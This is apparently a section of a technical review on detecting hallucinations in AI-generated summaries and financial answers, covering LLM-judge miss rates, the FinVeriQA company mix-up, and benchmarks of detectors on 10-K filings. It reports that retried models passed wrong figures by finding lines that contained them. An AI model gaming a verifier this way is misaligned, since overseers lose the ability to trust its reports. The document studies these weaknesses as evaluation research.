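*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate such disputes from real errors. Of the 2,044 summary sentences labelled for the study, about 8% were true only with the help of outside knowledge. One of these said the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters six times, while the source said he had collected six green jackets. A strict verifier will reject this sentence, although a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket will accept it.

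Fewer than 1% of the sentences had more than one reading, but in one of these the link itself was ambiguous. In the source, Turkey claimed that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", where the summary had "Syrian airspace". Whether that is an error depends on what "its" refers to, though the FaithBench annotators had all marked it as one.

Disputed sentences do not explain the detectors' misses, because Ding and colleagues removed them before scoring. GPT-5 found only 58.1% of the remaining unfaithful sentences, with a precision of 59.2%. DeepSeek-R1 found 64.0%, with a precision of 63.8%. Some of these sentences contained plainly relational errors, such as one that credited the fighter Conor McGregor with his opponent's eighth title defence. But the labels do not separate relational errors from invented content. For example, the "fabricated" class includes a sentence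 that credited a golfer with tying a record that belonged to the whole day's play. GPT-5's low recall therefore does not show which kind of error it missed more often.

Annotators also overlook relational errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a revised set. The revision added 3,540 marked passages, of which 900 (25%) were inconsistencies in numbers or logic. In one, the source reported that 100 people were ill, including 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The original annotators had marked nothing. A detector trained on their labels would learn to accept such errors.

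### Whether stronger judges have closed the gap

More capable models are not automatically better verifiers, at least with the prompt that Bai and colleagues used. In their test, GPT-4o missed 60% of the reversed links and the newer o3 missed 39%, which suggests some improvement. But with about 30 cases each, the difference could be chance. o3 may also simply have flagged texts more readily, since it wrongly flagged 12% of the clean texts, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 classified only 41% of the clean texts correctly. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the error rates may well be lower for the best models of late 2026.

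The results in *C2-Faith* (2026) are more encouraging. The researchers took correct chains of mathematical reasoning and replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version, for example by flipping a comparison or swapping two quantities. Of these changes, 79.8% were caught by all three judges in the test. This task is easier than checking a summary in one respect, because a judge can find a flipped comparison by following the argument. A summary that reverses cause and effect may be logical, so that a judge can find the error only by comparing the summary with its source.

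Training on the right examples helps, as it did with PAWS. Bai and colleagues trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on planted errors of the same types. Each missed only 1 of the 30 reversed links, but wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of the clean texts. They cost about $4 for the whole test, compared with $12.40 for o3 and $23.90 for GPT-5. When DeepSeek-V3.2 planted the errors, the trained models still named 77% to 80% of the reversed links correctly. Most of the gain disappeared on the FRANK summaries, whose errors arose naturally. The trained models named only 15% to 17% of the reversed links there, compared with 0% to 7% for the large models.

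Planted errors may be easier to catch in general. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports the same pattern for clinical notes, where one judge scored 0.939 on additions and alterations that the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated. Detection rates for single planted changes are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can read. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this with AI agents that look up results and place orders in patient records. The test covers actions instead of summaries, but some of its planted faults are broken links, such as an order for the wrong patient or a dose with the wrong unit. Six open-weight judges assessed 416 faulty runs and the correct runs from which Ghafouri had made them. The score for each type of fault was

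Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ counts the pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b₀₁ counts those in which it flagged only the correct one. A judge that flags everything gets a Δ of 0.

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their Δ was about zero. When judges saw the full run, including the data the record system returned, Δ rose to about 0.75. The hardest fault to detect was a clinical value that contradicted the record. This is a wrong number rather than a wrong link, so the ranking from news summaries does not hold for every task. Judges detected this fault less often when they could read the agent's reasoning, and its Δ fell by 0.18.

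## Correct numbers under the wrong company: the FinVeriQA case

A question-answering system can attach correct figures to the wrong company, because the company's name comes from the user's question while the figures come from a data store. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, report such a case from their own research prototype. When they asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it answered with figures from a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker, and its validator passed the answer on the first attempt.

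### How FinVeriQA writes and checks an answer

FinVeriQA answers questions about listed US companies from their filings and from live share prices. A question about figures goes through these steps:

1. Laya, a small model that only chooses between fixed options, picks one of five routes and screens out requests for investment advice. The route determines which programs run.
2. A data program loads revenue figures and passages from filings.
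3. Python calculates the changes and writes each result as a note with an ID. One note reads "Revenue FY2025 Q2: $7.10B, up 7.6% QoQ from FY2025 Q1 ($6.60B)", where QoQ means quarter on quarter.
4. Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, writes three to six sentences from the notes and passages. Its instructions are to copy numbers exactly and to cite the IDs of the notes and passages it uses.
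5. A validator, written in ordinary code, accepts or rejects the draft.

The researchers had good reason not to use Mistral-7B for the arithmetic. In a separate test, it got only 29 of 100 financial calculations right, and some of its mistakes reversed the direction of a change, such as turning a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. Python got all 100 right, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, got 49 of 50.

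For a draft d, a set of notes N and a set of passages P, the validator requires two set inclusions:

CitedIDs(d) ⊆ IDs(N ∪ P)

Numbers(d) ⊆ Numbers(N)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The first condition holds if every ID cited in the draft exists, and the second if every number in the draft occurs somewhere in the notes. If a draft fails, Mistral-7B gets one more attempt, and if that fails too, the system fills in a template from the notes.

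The rule ensures that every number in the answer comes from a note, but not that the answer attaches it to the right thing. A draft with "revenue fell 7.6%" would pass even if revenue rose 7.6%, because 7.6 is in the notes. A draft that swapped the quarterly and annual growth rates would also pass.

### The question about NVIDIA

On November 6, 2026, the researchers asked, "How did NVIDIA's revenue and margins change last quarter?" Laya correctly sent the question to the numbers route. But the data program on that route was not yet connected to company filings, and it loaded the AMD sample file instead.

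The answer gave revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter and 31.5% from a year earlier. NVIDIA (2026) had reported $96.2 billion for its latest quarter, more than 13 times as much. The sample figures do not match AMD's real results either. AMD (2025) had reported $7.69 billion for the second quarter of 2025, the period named in the note.

| | FinVeriQA's notes | NVIDIA, quarter to July 2026 | AMD, quarter to June 2025 |
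|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.10 billion | $96.22 billion | $7.69 billion |
| Previous quarter | $6.60 billion | $81.62 billion | $7.44 billion |
| Same quarter a year earlier | $5.40 billion | $46.74 billion | $5.84 billion |
| Change on the quarter | 7.6% | 18% | 3% |
| Change on the year | 31.5% | 106% | 32% |

The arithmetic was correct. The rise from $6.60 billion to $7.10 billion is 0.50/6.60, or 7.6%, and the rise from $5.40 billion is 1.70/5.40, or 31.5%. The answer also gave a rise of 42.0% from $5.00 billion over six quarters, which is correct as well. The second condition therefore compared this set with the notes:

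Numbers(d) = {7.10, 7.6, 31.5, 5.40, 42.0, 5.00}

All six numbers were in the notes and every ID the draft cited existed, so both conditions held. The word "NVIDIA" is neither a number nor an ID, so the draft would have passed with any other company's name in its place.

The validator would have rejected a draft with the correct figure, $96.2 billion, because the notes did not contain it. After a second such draft, the system would have fallen back on the template and shown the AMD sample figures anyway.

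The answer also left out margins, which the question had asked about. The program that writes the notes calculates only changes in revenue, so Mistral-7B had no margin to report. NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 75.0%, up from 74.9% in the previous quarter and 72.4% a year earlier. Neither condition requires a draft to answer the whole question.

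The interface gave the reader little warning. It showed a confidence of 0.87, which was Laya's confidence in the route, not in the answer. The chart was labeled "SAMPLE DATA", but the text presented the figures as NVIDIA's.

### The question about Alphabet

The researchers also asked about the tone and outlook of Alphabet's latest 10-K, the annual report that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Laya again chose the right route, with a confidence of 0.87. The data program then reused the AMD items stored in the system's memory from the NVIDIA question.

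Mistral-7B labelled five of the eight sample passages positive and three negative, and the researchers judged seven of these labels clearly right. But the passages were about data centres, gaming and consoles, which fit AMD's business, not Alphabet's. The answer attributed their tone to Alphabet's report. It also left out the five-to-three split and repeated the revenue notes from the earlier question. The validator passed the answer on the first attempt.

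Each answer also cited passage P2 for a sentence that is not in it. The evidence did contain the wording, in passages six and seven of the sample file. Rajpurohit and colleagues suspect that the prompt and the list of sources shown to the reader number the passages differently. The first condition cannot catch this error because P2 exists.

A fault in the data path, already known to the researchers, caused the company mix-up, so the case is evidence about what the validator lets through, not how often language models confuse companies. Models can make such errors without a data fault, though at very different rates. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that in simulated customer service for a telecoms company, Qwen3-32B attributed one item's facts to another in 54.1% of runs, while Gemma-4-31B made this or a related error in 0.6%.

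The live test cannot give an error rate for FinVeriQA either. It had five questions, and only the two about NVIDIA and Alphabet described here went through the routed system and its validator. The other three used a simpler mode.

### How often a similar check passes wrong figures

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) measured error rates for a comparable check. Ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 large US companies. For each question, a model received three pages and had to return a figure, a page number and a verbatim quote. The checker passed an answer if the quote was on the cited page and contained the figure.

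For each of the ten models, between 36 and 151 of the 1,000 answers gave a wrong figure and still passed, for a total of 944. Most of these errors were relational, since 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% took the figure from another period or column of the right line.

One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 30, 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, quoted the correct line, which contains the figures −1,496, 636, −2,874 and 3,145. It answered −2,874 instead of 3,145.

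FinVeriQA also allows a second attempt. When Nandula told the models which check they had failed and let them try again, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed stayed the same or rose for every model. With Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became wrong answers that passed. A model can get a wrong value past the checker by finding a line that contains it.

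Reasoning before answering worked better. For every model with a reasoning mode, it reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, for example from 110 to 61 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. It also made the models generate 8 to 67 times as much text.

### A controlled test with one corrupted figure

Rajpurohit and colleagues ran a controlled study to see how much it matters which source a verifier checks against. They used questions from *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,185 questions about the filings of 22 companies. Each question has a reference answer and the passages that support it.

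The researchers sampled 60 questions whose answer contains a figure found verbatim in a supporting passage. They replaced that figure in the passage with one 18% or 27% higher or lower, so that $50 million might become $59 million, and left the rest unchanged. Mistral-7B answered from the corrupted passage, and the researchers ran two checks on each answer. The shared-evidence check passed an answer if its figure appeared in the corrupted passage, while the independent-source check passed it only if the figure appeared in the original.

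The researchers repeated the study on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers.

| Result with the corrupted passage | Mistral-7B (60 questions) | DeepSeek-R1-8B (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the shared-evidence check | 35% | 68% |
| Flagged by the independent-source check | 77% | 90% |
| Flagged only by the independent-source check | 25 answers | 9 answers |
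| Flagged only by the shared-evidence check | 0 answers | 0 answers |

For Mistral-7B the 95% intervals are 23% to 47% and 65% to 87%, so the difference is clear despite the small sample.

Since the two passages differ in only one figure, the counts also suggest what kind of error each check caught. The 25 answers from Mistral-7B that only the independent-source check flagged must have contained the planted figure. Both checks flagged another 21, whose figures were in neither passage. The remaining 14 passed both checks, so their wrong figures were in the original passage, where they presumably belonged to another item or year. This breakdown is approximate because the researchers matched figures by their significant digits.

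The 14 misses show a limit of the independent-source check as the researchers built it. The check looks for the figure anywhere in the original passage, so it catches a wrong value but not a correct value linked to the wrong thing. For example, it would pass the false summary about Southern revenue. It would probably have caught the NVIDIA error, because $7.10 billion is unlikely to appear in a passage with NVIDIA's latest revenue.

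The same breakdown explains most of the higher shared-evidence rate for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Of its 40 answers, 27 gave figures that appeared in neither passage, and only 9 repeated the planted figure. The 68% is therefore weak evidence that shared-evidence checks work better on reasoning models.

The 77% is an upper bound on what this kind of check would catch in practice, because the check used the uncorrupted passage. A deployed system would have to find the right filing and the right figure by itself, as VeriFin and FinGround are designed to do. Even then, a consistent answer based on the wrong financial item may pass, as *FinVerify* (2026) notes of its own checks.

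The corruption also changed values but left the relations intact. The study therefore explains how an error in the data gets past a shared-evidence check, but it does not measure how often either check would catch a swapped company or year.

In a further test that came closer to that situation, the researchers replaced the supporting passage with one of FinRank's confusable passages, which Mansouri and colleagues had hand-picked from other parts of the same filing, other periods and comparable companies. Mistral-7B then mostly declined to answer instead of giving a wrong figure, so even a weak model does not always accept evidence about the wrong company. It may have accepted the AMD figures because the note gave a period but no company name, though the researchers did not test this.

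Such passages probably reach the writer often. In tests by Mansouri and colleagues, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters ranked only 44.8% of the supporting passages in its top ten results.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another common safeguard is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested this by sampling five answers to each question. They measured agreement as the share of answers that gave the most common figure, and accuracy as how often that figure was right.

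| | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, original passage | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Agreement, corrupted passage | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy, original passage | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy, corrupted passage | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0 while its agreement rose slightly. More samples would probably not have helped, because they would all have come from the same corrupted passage.

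Rajpurohit and colleagues describe this as false confidence, which is a little strong for an agreement of 0.59, or about three samples in five. The score is misleading mainly because it did not fall when every answer became wrong. The description does not fit DeepSeek-R1-8B, whose agreement of 0.20 is what five different answers would give. A user who relied on that score would have had reason to doubt the result.

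Asking different models does not solve the problem if they all receive the same evidence. In a security test reported in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from three vendors read the same deliberately corrupted passages. Their agreement was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time.

Agreement can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation (0.20 to 0.59) between agreement and correctness. When at least 80% of one frontier model's samples agreed on a difficult science question, the model was wrong 48% of the time.

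### Entity, support and coverage checks

Rajpurohit and colleagues plan to check each figure against the original filing or its XBRL value, fetched separately from the copy the writer used. They also propose three checks for the failures in the live test.

The entity check compares the company in each note with the company in the question. It would have stopped the NVIDIA and Alphabet answers, and it takes almost no extra work if each note includes the company's stock ticker. It would not catch last year's figure for the right company, so the period needs a similar check. The researchers propose recording the company, period, filing and route for items that the system reuses from memory.

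The support check tests whether each cited passage supports its sentence, which would expose the P2 citations. It is harder to automate because it needs an NLI model or an LLM judge, both of which have the weaknesses described earlier. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for a related problem in medicine, answers that attribute a clinical trial's finding to a patient's chart. On a test with many similar sources, the verifier was fairly good at blocking bad claims, with an F1 of 0.846. But it identified both the right source and how it related to the claim only 22.9% of the time, and 12.7% when the evidence included similar records from the wrong patient or chart.

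The coverage check determines whether the answer deals with every part of the question. It would have flagged the missing margins in the NVIDIA answer and the missing split of positive and negative passages in the Alphabet answer. Rajpurohit and colleagues have not yet tested any of the three checks, but plan to ask the same five questions again after adding them.

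## Six kinds of detector tested on company annual reports

The support check proposed for FinVeriQA depends on an NLI model or an LLM judge. *FinReflectKG - HalluBench* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested both, and four other kinds of detector, on answers about the annual reports of 57 large US companies. Several detectors scored barely higher than a program that accepts every answer. When the researchers also supplied triples extracted from the reports, as a knowledge graph would, most of the remaining advantage over that program disappeared.

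### Building the benchmark

The benchmark, which the paper also calls FinBench-QA-Hallucination, starts from the 10-K filings of S&P 100 companies for fiscal year 2024. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, extracted triples from every page. These triples combine a value, its unit and its period in one string so that they also record the year. For example, "Capital expenditures, Has_Value_Merged, 0.7bn-USD-FY-2024" means the company's capital expenditures were $0.7 billion in fiscal 2024.

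The researchers dropped pages with fewer than ten triples and sampled from the rest. For each sampled page, they gave Qwen3-235B the text and five to seven randomly chosen triples. The model had to write questions whose answers both the text and a triple supported, name the triple it had used, and cite the relevant lines. The researchers warned in the prompt that some triples might be wrong and instructed the model to avoid those. Any errors in the roughly 5,000 question-answer pairs therefore occurred naturally, despite the instruction to write supported answers.

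To get more hard cases, the researchers had Qwen3-235B grade each pair "Keep" or "Drop" and told it to drop anything doubtful. They chose 300 pages with at least one "Drop" and took all 1,302 pairs from those pages. Because of this selection, the share of wrong answers in the benchmark does not measure Qwen3-235B's error rate.

Nine of the company's AI researchers and engineers reviewed the pairs without seeing these grades. They counted an answer as supported only if it was correct according to the page and both the named triple and the cited lines backed it. They rejected an answer if it left out a unit given in the source, if it assumed one the source did not give, or if its triple contained a wrong value. Nobody reviewed 471 of the pairs, and the reviewers threw out another 59 because the question was too vague. After a few technical exclusions, 755 pairs remained, of which 513 (68%)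 were supported and 242 (32%) were not.

### A program that accepts every answer

Each detector evaluated all 755 answers twice, first with only the page text and then with the triples added. Two LLM judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, graded answers from 1 to 5. Lynx-8B, a smaller judge fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, returned a pass or a fail. The other four kinds were an NLI model, Vectara's consistency classifier, the span detector LettuceDetect, and embedding similarity, which scored each answer by its similarity to the closest line on the page.

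The table gives each detector's best scores. The last row is a program that accepts everything, which the paper does not include.

| Detector | F1, text only | F1, with triples | MCC, text only | MCC, with triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Lynx-8B judge | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| Vectara classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
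| LettuceDetect | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Stella embeddings | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 |
| NLI model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 |
| Accept everything | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0 | 0 |

The F1 scores look respectable until one works out the last row. Kumar and colleagues treat supported answers as the positive class, so a true positive is a supported answer that the detector accepts. A program that accepts everything gets all 513 of these right, wrongly accepts the 242 unsupported answers, and rejects nothing:

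F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 × 513 / (2 × 513 + 242) = 0.809

The NLI model's F1 on the text alone was also 0.809, and it behaved much like this program, labelling 98% of the answers supported. It rejected only 13 of the 242 unsupported answers, and only 4 when it was also given the triples.

This may be partly because the researchers gave the model the page text as the premise and the question plus the answer as the hypothesis, without splitting the page into sentences as SummaC does. The result is therefore weak evidence against NLI in general.

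With the triples, all the detectors scored between 0.806 and 0.824. Only the Qwen3-235B judge and the Qwen embeddings beat the accept-everything program by more than 0.001, and GPT-OSS-120B fell slightly below it.

Domyn, the company where the researchers work, reports in its summary *FinReflectKG* (2026) that LLM judges and embeddings performed best on the text alone, with F1 between 0.82 and 0.86. The summary leaves out the baseline, so a reader can't tell that 0.82 is only about 0.01 better than no checking. The ranking is also wrong, since Vectara's classifier and LettuceDetect both had a higher F1 than either embedding model. Some benchmarks do include baselines. *HalluScan* (2026), for example, has one that flags every answer and another that always picks the more common label.

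MCC is more informative here because accepting everything scores 0. On the text alone, every detector scored above 0, and the two large judges reached about 0.5. The paper does not list their false accepts, but the scores allow a rough estimate for Qwen3-235B. Its F1 of 0.863 and MCC of 0.505 are consistent with rejecting about 116 of the 242 unsupported answers and about 28 supported ones. The best detector in the test therefore probably accepted about half of the unsupported answers. With the triples, its scores are consistent with no more than about 30 correct rejections. These estimates assume that each pair of scores comes from the same cut-off, which is uncertain, but they agree with the judge's overall loss of accuracy.

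### Why the triples did harm

Kumar and colleagues counted how often the triples changed a verdict for better or worse.

| Detector | Helped | Hurt | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B judge | 20 | 93 | −73 |
| Vectara classifier | 24 | 90 | −66 |
| Lynx-8B judge | 37 | 76 | −39 |
| LettuceDetect | 15 | 52 | −37 |
| Qwen embeddings | 22 | 31 | −9 |
| NLI model | 6 | 9 | −3 |

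The Qwen3-235B judge had a net loss of 73 correct verdicts, which lowered its accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. Its MCC fell by 59%, compared with 84% for LettuceDetect, 44% for Vectara's classifier and 9% for the Qwen embeddings. The paper's abstract gives a range of 44% to 84% and mentions the embeddings as an exception, but leaves out the NLI model, whose MCC fell by 34%. Few of the NLI model's verdicts changed because it was already accepting almost everything, so the small number of changes is not evidence of robustness.

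The researchers read through the failures and found that the LLM judges tended to follow a triple even when the page text contradicted it. The most common fault in the triples was a wrong period. Others contained invented entities, wrong values, or facts carried over from another context.

A constructed example shows how this produces a false accept. Suppose a page reports capital expenditures of $0.7 billion for 2024 and $0.6 billion for 2023, but the extraction step produces the triple "Capital expenditures, Has_Value_Merged, 0.6bn-USD-FY-2024". A model that writes from this triple answers that the company spent $0.6 billion in 2024. A judge with only the page has to find the right column of the table and may well notice the error, but a judge that also has the triple can accept the answer because the triple matches it exactly.

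The triple comes from the same page as the text, although it looks like a second source, and the extra step that produces it can introduce errors. If an answer came from a faulty triple, checking it against that triple is the worst kind of shared-evidence check. The triples did help in some cases, mainly by stating a relationship that the text only implied.

Faulty triples are common. Dimino, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *FinReflectKG - EvalBench*, assessed triples that the same extraction method produced from S&P 100 filings for the same year. Three LLM judges found 84.8% of them faithful to the text. They found only 64.2% precise, meaning that the triple named specific entities and exact amounts or dates. If 15.2% of triples are unfaithful and the errors are independent, the chance that a set of six contains at least one is

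1 − 0.848⁶ ≈ 0.63

The real figure could be higher or lower, because errors may cluster on difficult pages, the judges were told to reject anything uncertain, and Kumar and colleagues applied the method's automatic corrections loosely to keep natural errors in the data.

Stricter corrections might still have left the wrong years in place. According to the survey *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), one model in the extraction method checks the entity and relation labels against a fixed schema, and another revises or drops the triples that fail. A triple that pairs last year's figure with this year's date can pass this check because its labels are valid.

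The embeddings lost little, probably because the closest line on the page usually stays the closest when a few triples are added. But they also started lower, and their best MCC with triples, 0.288, is below what every detector except the NLI model achieved on the text alone. Leaving the triples out would have been the simplest remedy for these detectors.

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), supports the explanation that models favour triples. The researchers gave 12 models questions together with a text and a set of triples, and falsified one of the two sources. Answering questions is a different task from checking answers. GPT-5.1 answered 87% of the simpler questions exactly right when both sources were correct, 52% when the text was false, and 32% when the triples were false. Some loss was unavoidable because nothing in the evidence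 marked which source was wrong, but the gap of 20 percentage points between the last two conditions is evidence of a preference for triples.

Asking the models to reason step by step improved the results with false triples for 11 of the 12, but did not make them reliably better at choosing between sources. For example, one triple correctly said that Richard Nixon died in New York City, while a doctored text said Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when asked directly, but when told to reason first it chose Los Angeles because the text was more detailed.

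The preference also depends on the model and the question. On harder questions that required both sources, the three reasoning models in the test lost proportionally more performance from false text than from false triples. But reasoning does not always protect a model from bad triples. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and its MCC in the 10-K benchmark fell by 68% when it had the triples.

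### Weaknesses of the test

Only one person annotated each answer, so the benchmark has no measure of how often two reviewers would have agreed. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, argue for several expert labels per item and collected up to six for their own benchmark. Having a second person check only a sample takes less work. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, did this for 300 of their 900 answers and measured a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81.

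The reviewers were also engineers with some finance experience, not accountants. Reviewing takes less expertise because every answer needs a triple and a cited line, and most questions only require finding a stated fact. But a reviewer who doesn't know the difference between operating income and net income attributable to shareholders could still approve a figure from the wrong line.

A more serious problem is that a wrong triple can make a correct answer count as unsupported. Suppose the page gives capital expenditures of $0.7 billion for 2024 and the answer repeats this, but the named triple has the wrong year. Under the annotation rules, the reviewer rejects the answer. A detector given only the page rightly accepts it, but the benchmark counts this as a false accept. The text-only scores are therefore too low by some unknown amount. This problem can't explain why adding the triples made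 results worse, because a detector given the triple could detect the conflict.

The way the researchers chose cut-offs also made the scores too high. For each detector, they tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 on the 755 answers and reported the best result. Valjakka and colleagues regard a score obtained this way as an optimistic upper bound. For their main estimate, they choose the cut-off on two thirds of the data and test it on the rest.

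The researchers also optimised the cut-off separately for each measure, so the F1 and MCC in one row of the table may come from different cut-offs. For example, if the NLI model made its 13 correct rejections at the cut-off that gave its F1 of 0.809, it must also have rejected about 9 supported answers. Those counts give an MCC of 0.10, but the MCC in the table is 0.177. A company using the model would have to pick one cut-off, so it could not get both scores.

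Qwen3-235B extracted the triples, wrote the answers, helped choose the pages and then acted as a judge. Every chosen page had at least one pair that Qwen had marked for removal, so the sample may contain more errors of the kind it can recognise. Any advantage for Qwen was probably small, because GPT-OSS-120B scored almost as well on the text alone and had no part in building the benchmark.

The benchmark is stronger for using natural errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on hallucinations a model wrote on request, but only 66% to 69% on natural ones.

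Natural errors come in many kinds, though, and the benchmark gives no detection rates by kind. It counts an answer as unsupported if it lacks its unit or adds something that isn't on the page, and neither is a relational error. Relational errors may well be a minority in real use. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on a financial chatbot in Korea for which experts confirmed 224 hallucinations. Only 45 of these contradicted the source or the earlier conversation, while 82 added unsupported details or opinions.

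The test on SEC filings by Chen and colleagues, in which a language model planted the errors, offers the best comparison of miss rates by error type. Their original judge missed 6.8% of wrong numbers, 11.1% of wrong periods, 17.6% of wrong entities and 38.2% of reasoning errors. It was better at catching small edits to a correct answer than large rewrites, which is mildly encouraging for relational errors because they often change only a word or two. A second table in the paper gives different rates for some of these errors and shows the judge catching every wrong period, but in both tables the judge missed reasoning errors most often of the four, followed by wrong entities.

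The judges in the 10-K benchmark were open models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. Cho and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 808 chatbot answers about Korean finance, half of them with a planted error. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the errors and Gemini 83.9%, and about 88% of each model's flags were correct. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.823 and Gemini 0.860, compared with 0.667 for flagging every answer. One of the weaker models, the Korean kanana-2-30b, scored 0.650, below that baseline. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models missed fewer altered numbers but were hardly better at noticing a misused financial term.

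## Wrong year, wrong line, wrong formula: checking figures against filed data

The detectors tested on 10-K pages had to work out from the text which line and year a figure belonged to. For US-listed companies, a program can look this up, because the XBRL tags in their filed reports specify each figure's concept, period and unit. Checking a claim against this data can catch a wrong year or line that number matching misses. The check works only for claims that contain figures, and only if the verifier looks up the right filed figures.

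### What identifies a figure

Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) lists the company's operating expenses for three fiscal years, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Research and development | Selling, general and administrative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34,550 | 27,601 | 62,151 |
| 2024 | 31,370 | 26,097 | 57,467 |
| 2023 | 29,915 | 24,932 | 54,847 |

To report the 2025 total correctly, a model must use the right concept, period, unit and formula. The concept is total operating expenses, which in Apple's accounts excludes the $220,960 million cost of sales. The period is the fiscal year that ended on September 27, 2025, so it includes the last three months of 2024. The unit is millions of dollars, although the same statement gives shares in thousands. The formula adds the two kinds of operating expense for that year: 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151.

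Suppose a model answers that Apple's operating expenses were $57,467 million in 2025. Number matching accepts this because 57,467 appears in the source, just as FinVeriQA's validator accepted AMD's revenue under NVIDIA's name. Asking the model to quote its evidence does not help either, since the line in Apple's report that gives the total lists all three years. A period check looks up the figure for the year named in the claim, finds $62,151 million, and rejects the answer as $4,684 million too low.

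A verifier that looks for contradictions in the text may also struggle with wrong periods. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an investment practitioner compared memos written by AI agents with their sources and found some claims about times outside the period the sources covered. A verifier may label such claims "unverified" instead of "refuted" because no single sentence in the sources contradicts them. The practitioner also found confused concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow used interchangeably.

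XBRL removes much of this ambiguity. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in finance, includes an auditing task in which identifying a single fact requires the filing, the concept, the period and, where necessary, a "dimension" such as a business segment. Filings also contain calculation links, which specify how figures combine. For Apple, a link can show that research and development plus selling, general and administrative expenses make up the total. Each item in a link has a weight, usually +1 or −1, so signs matter too. Apple's other income was −$321 million in 2025 and +$269 million in 2024, and a model that drops the minus sign turns an expense into income.

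### How often systems pick the wrong row or year

Nandula's test of small open models gives the best count of such errors. Among the wrong answers that passed the quote check, the most common error was a wrong scale, followed by a wrong period or column. The remaining 13% gave a figure for the wrong item. Some of the scale errors were hard to avoid, because 30 of the benchmark's questions came with a page that did not state the unit.

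The models also did worse when the question concerned an earlier period. On the main financial statements, the ten models correctly answered 79% of questions about the current period but only about 67% of those about the prior period. For Ministral-3-8B, accuracy fell from 93% to 65%. A likely reason is that the current year usually comes first in these tables, so a model that reads the first number on the line often answers current-period questions correctly.

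*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about SEC filings, including 2,500 that required tracking one company over several years. Even when given the right passages, the best model, GPT-5 with web search, answered only 43.5% of these multi-year questions fully correctly, compared with 85.9% for human experts. In one case, the source gave revenue shares of 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023. A model reported both figures but swapped the years, turning a decline into a rise.

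Wrong periods made up 5.03% of the errors in the multi-year questions, a larger share than in the other two tasks. Invented trends made up 8.43%. Both figures are approximate because three LLM judges labelled the errors and the researchers kept any error type that at least one judge named. The two types can also overlap, since swapping two years creates a false trend.

Some wrong-year errors begin with retrieval. Jiang and colleagues found that a keyword search located evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time in the multi-year questions, compared with 74.7% for an embedding model trained on financial text. A year is a distinctive keyword, but passages from two successive annual reports can be so similar in meaning that their embeddings barely differ.

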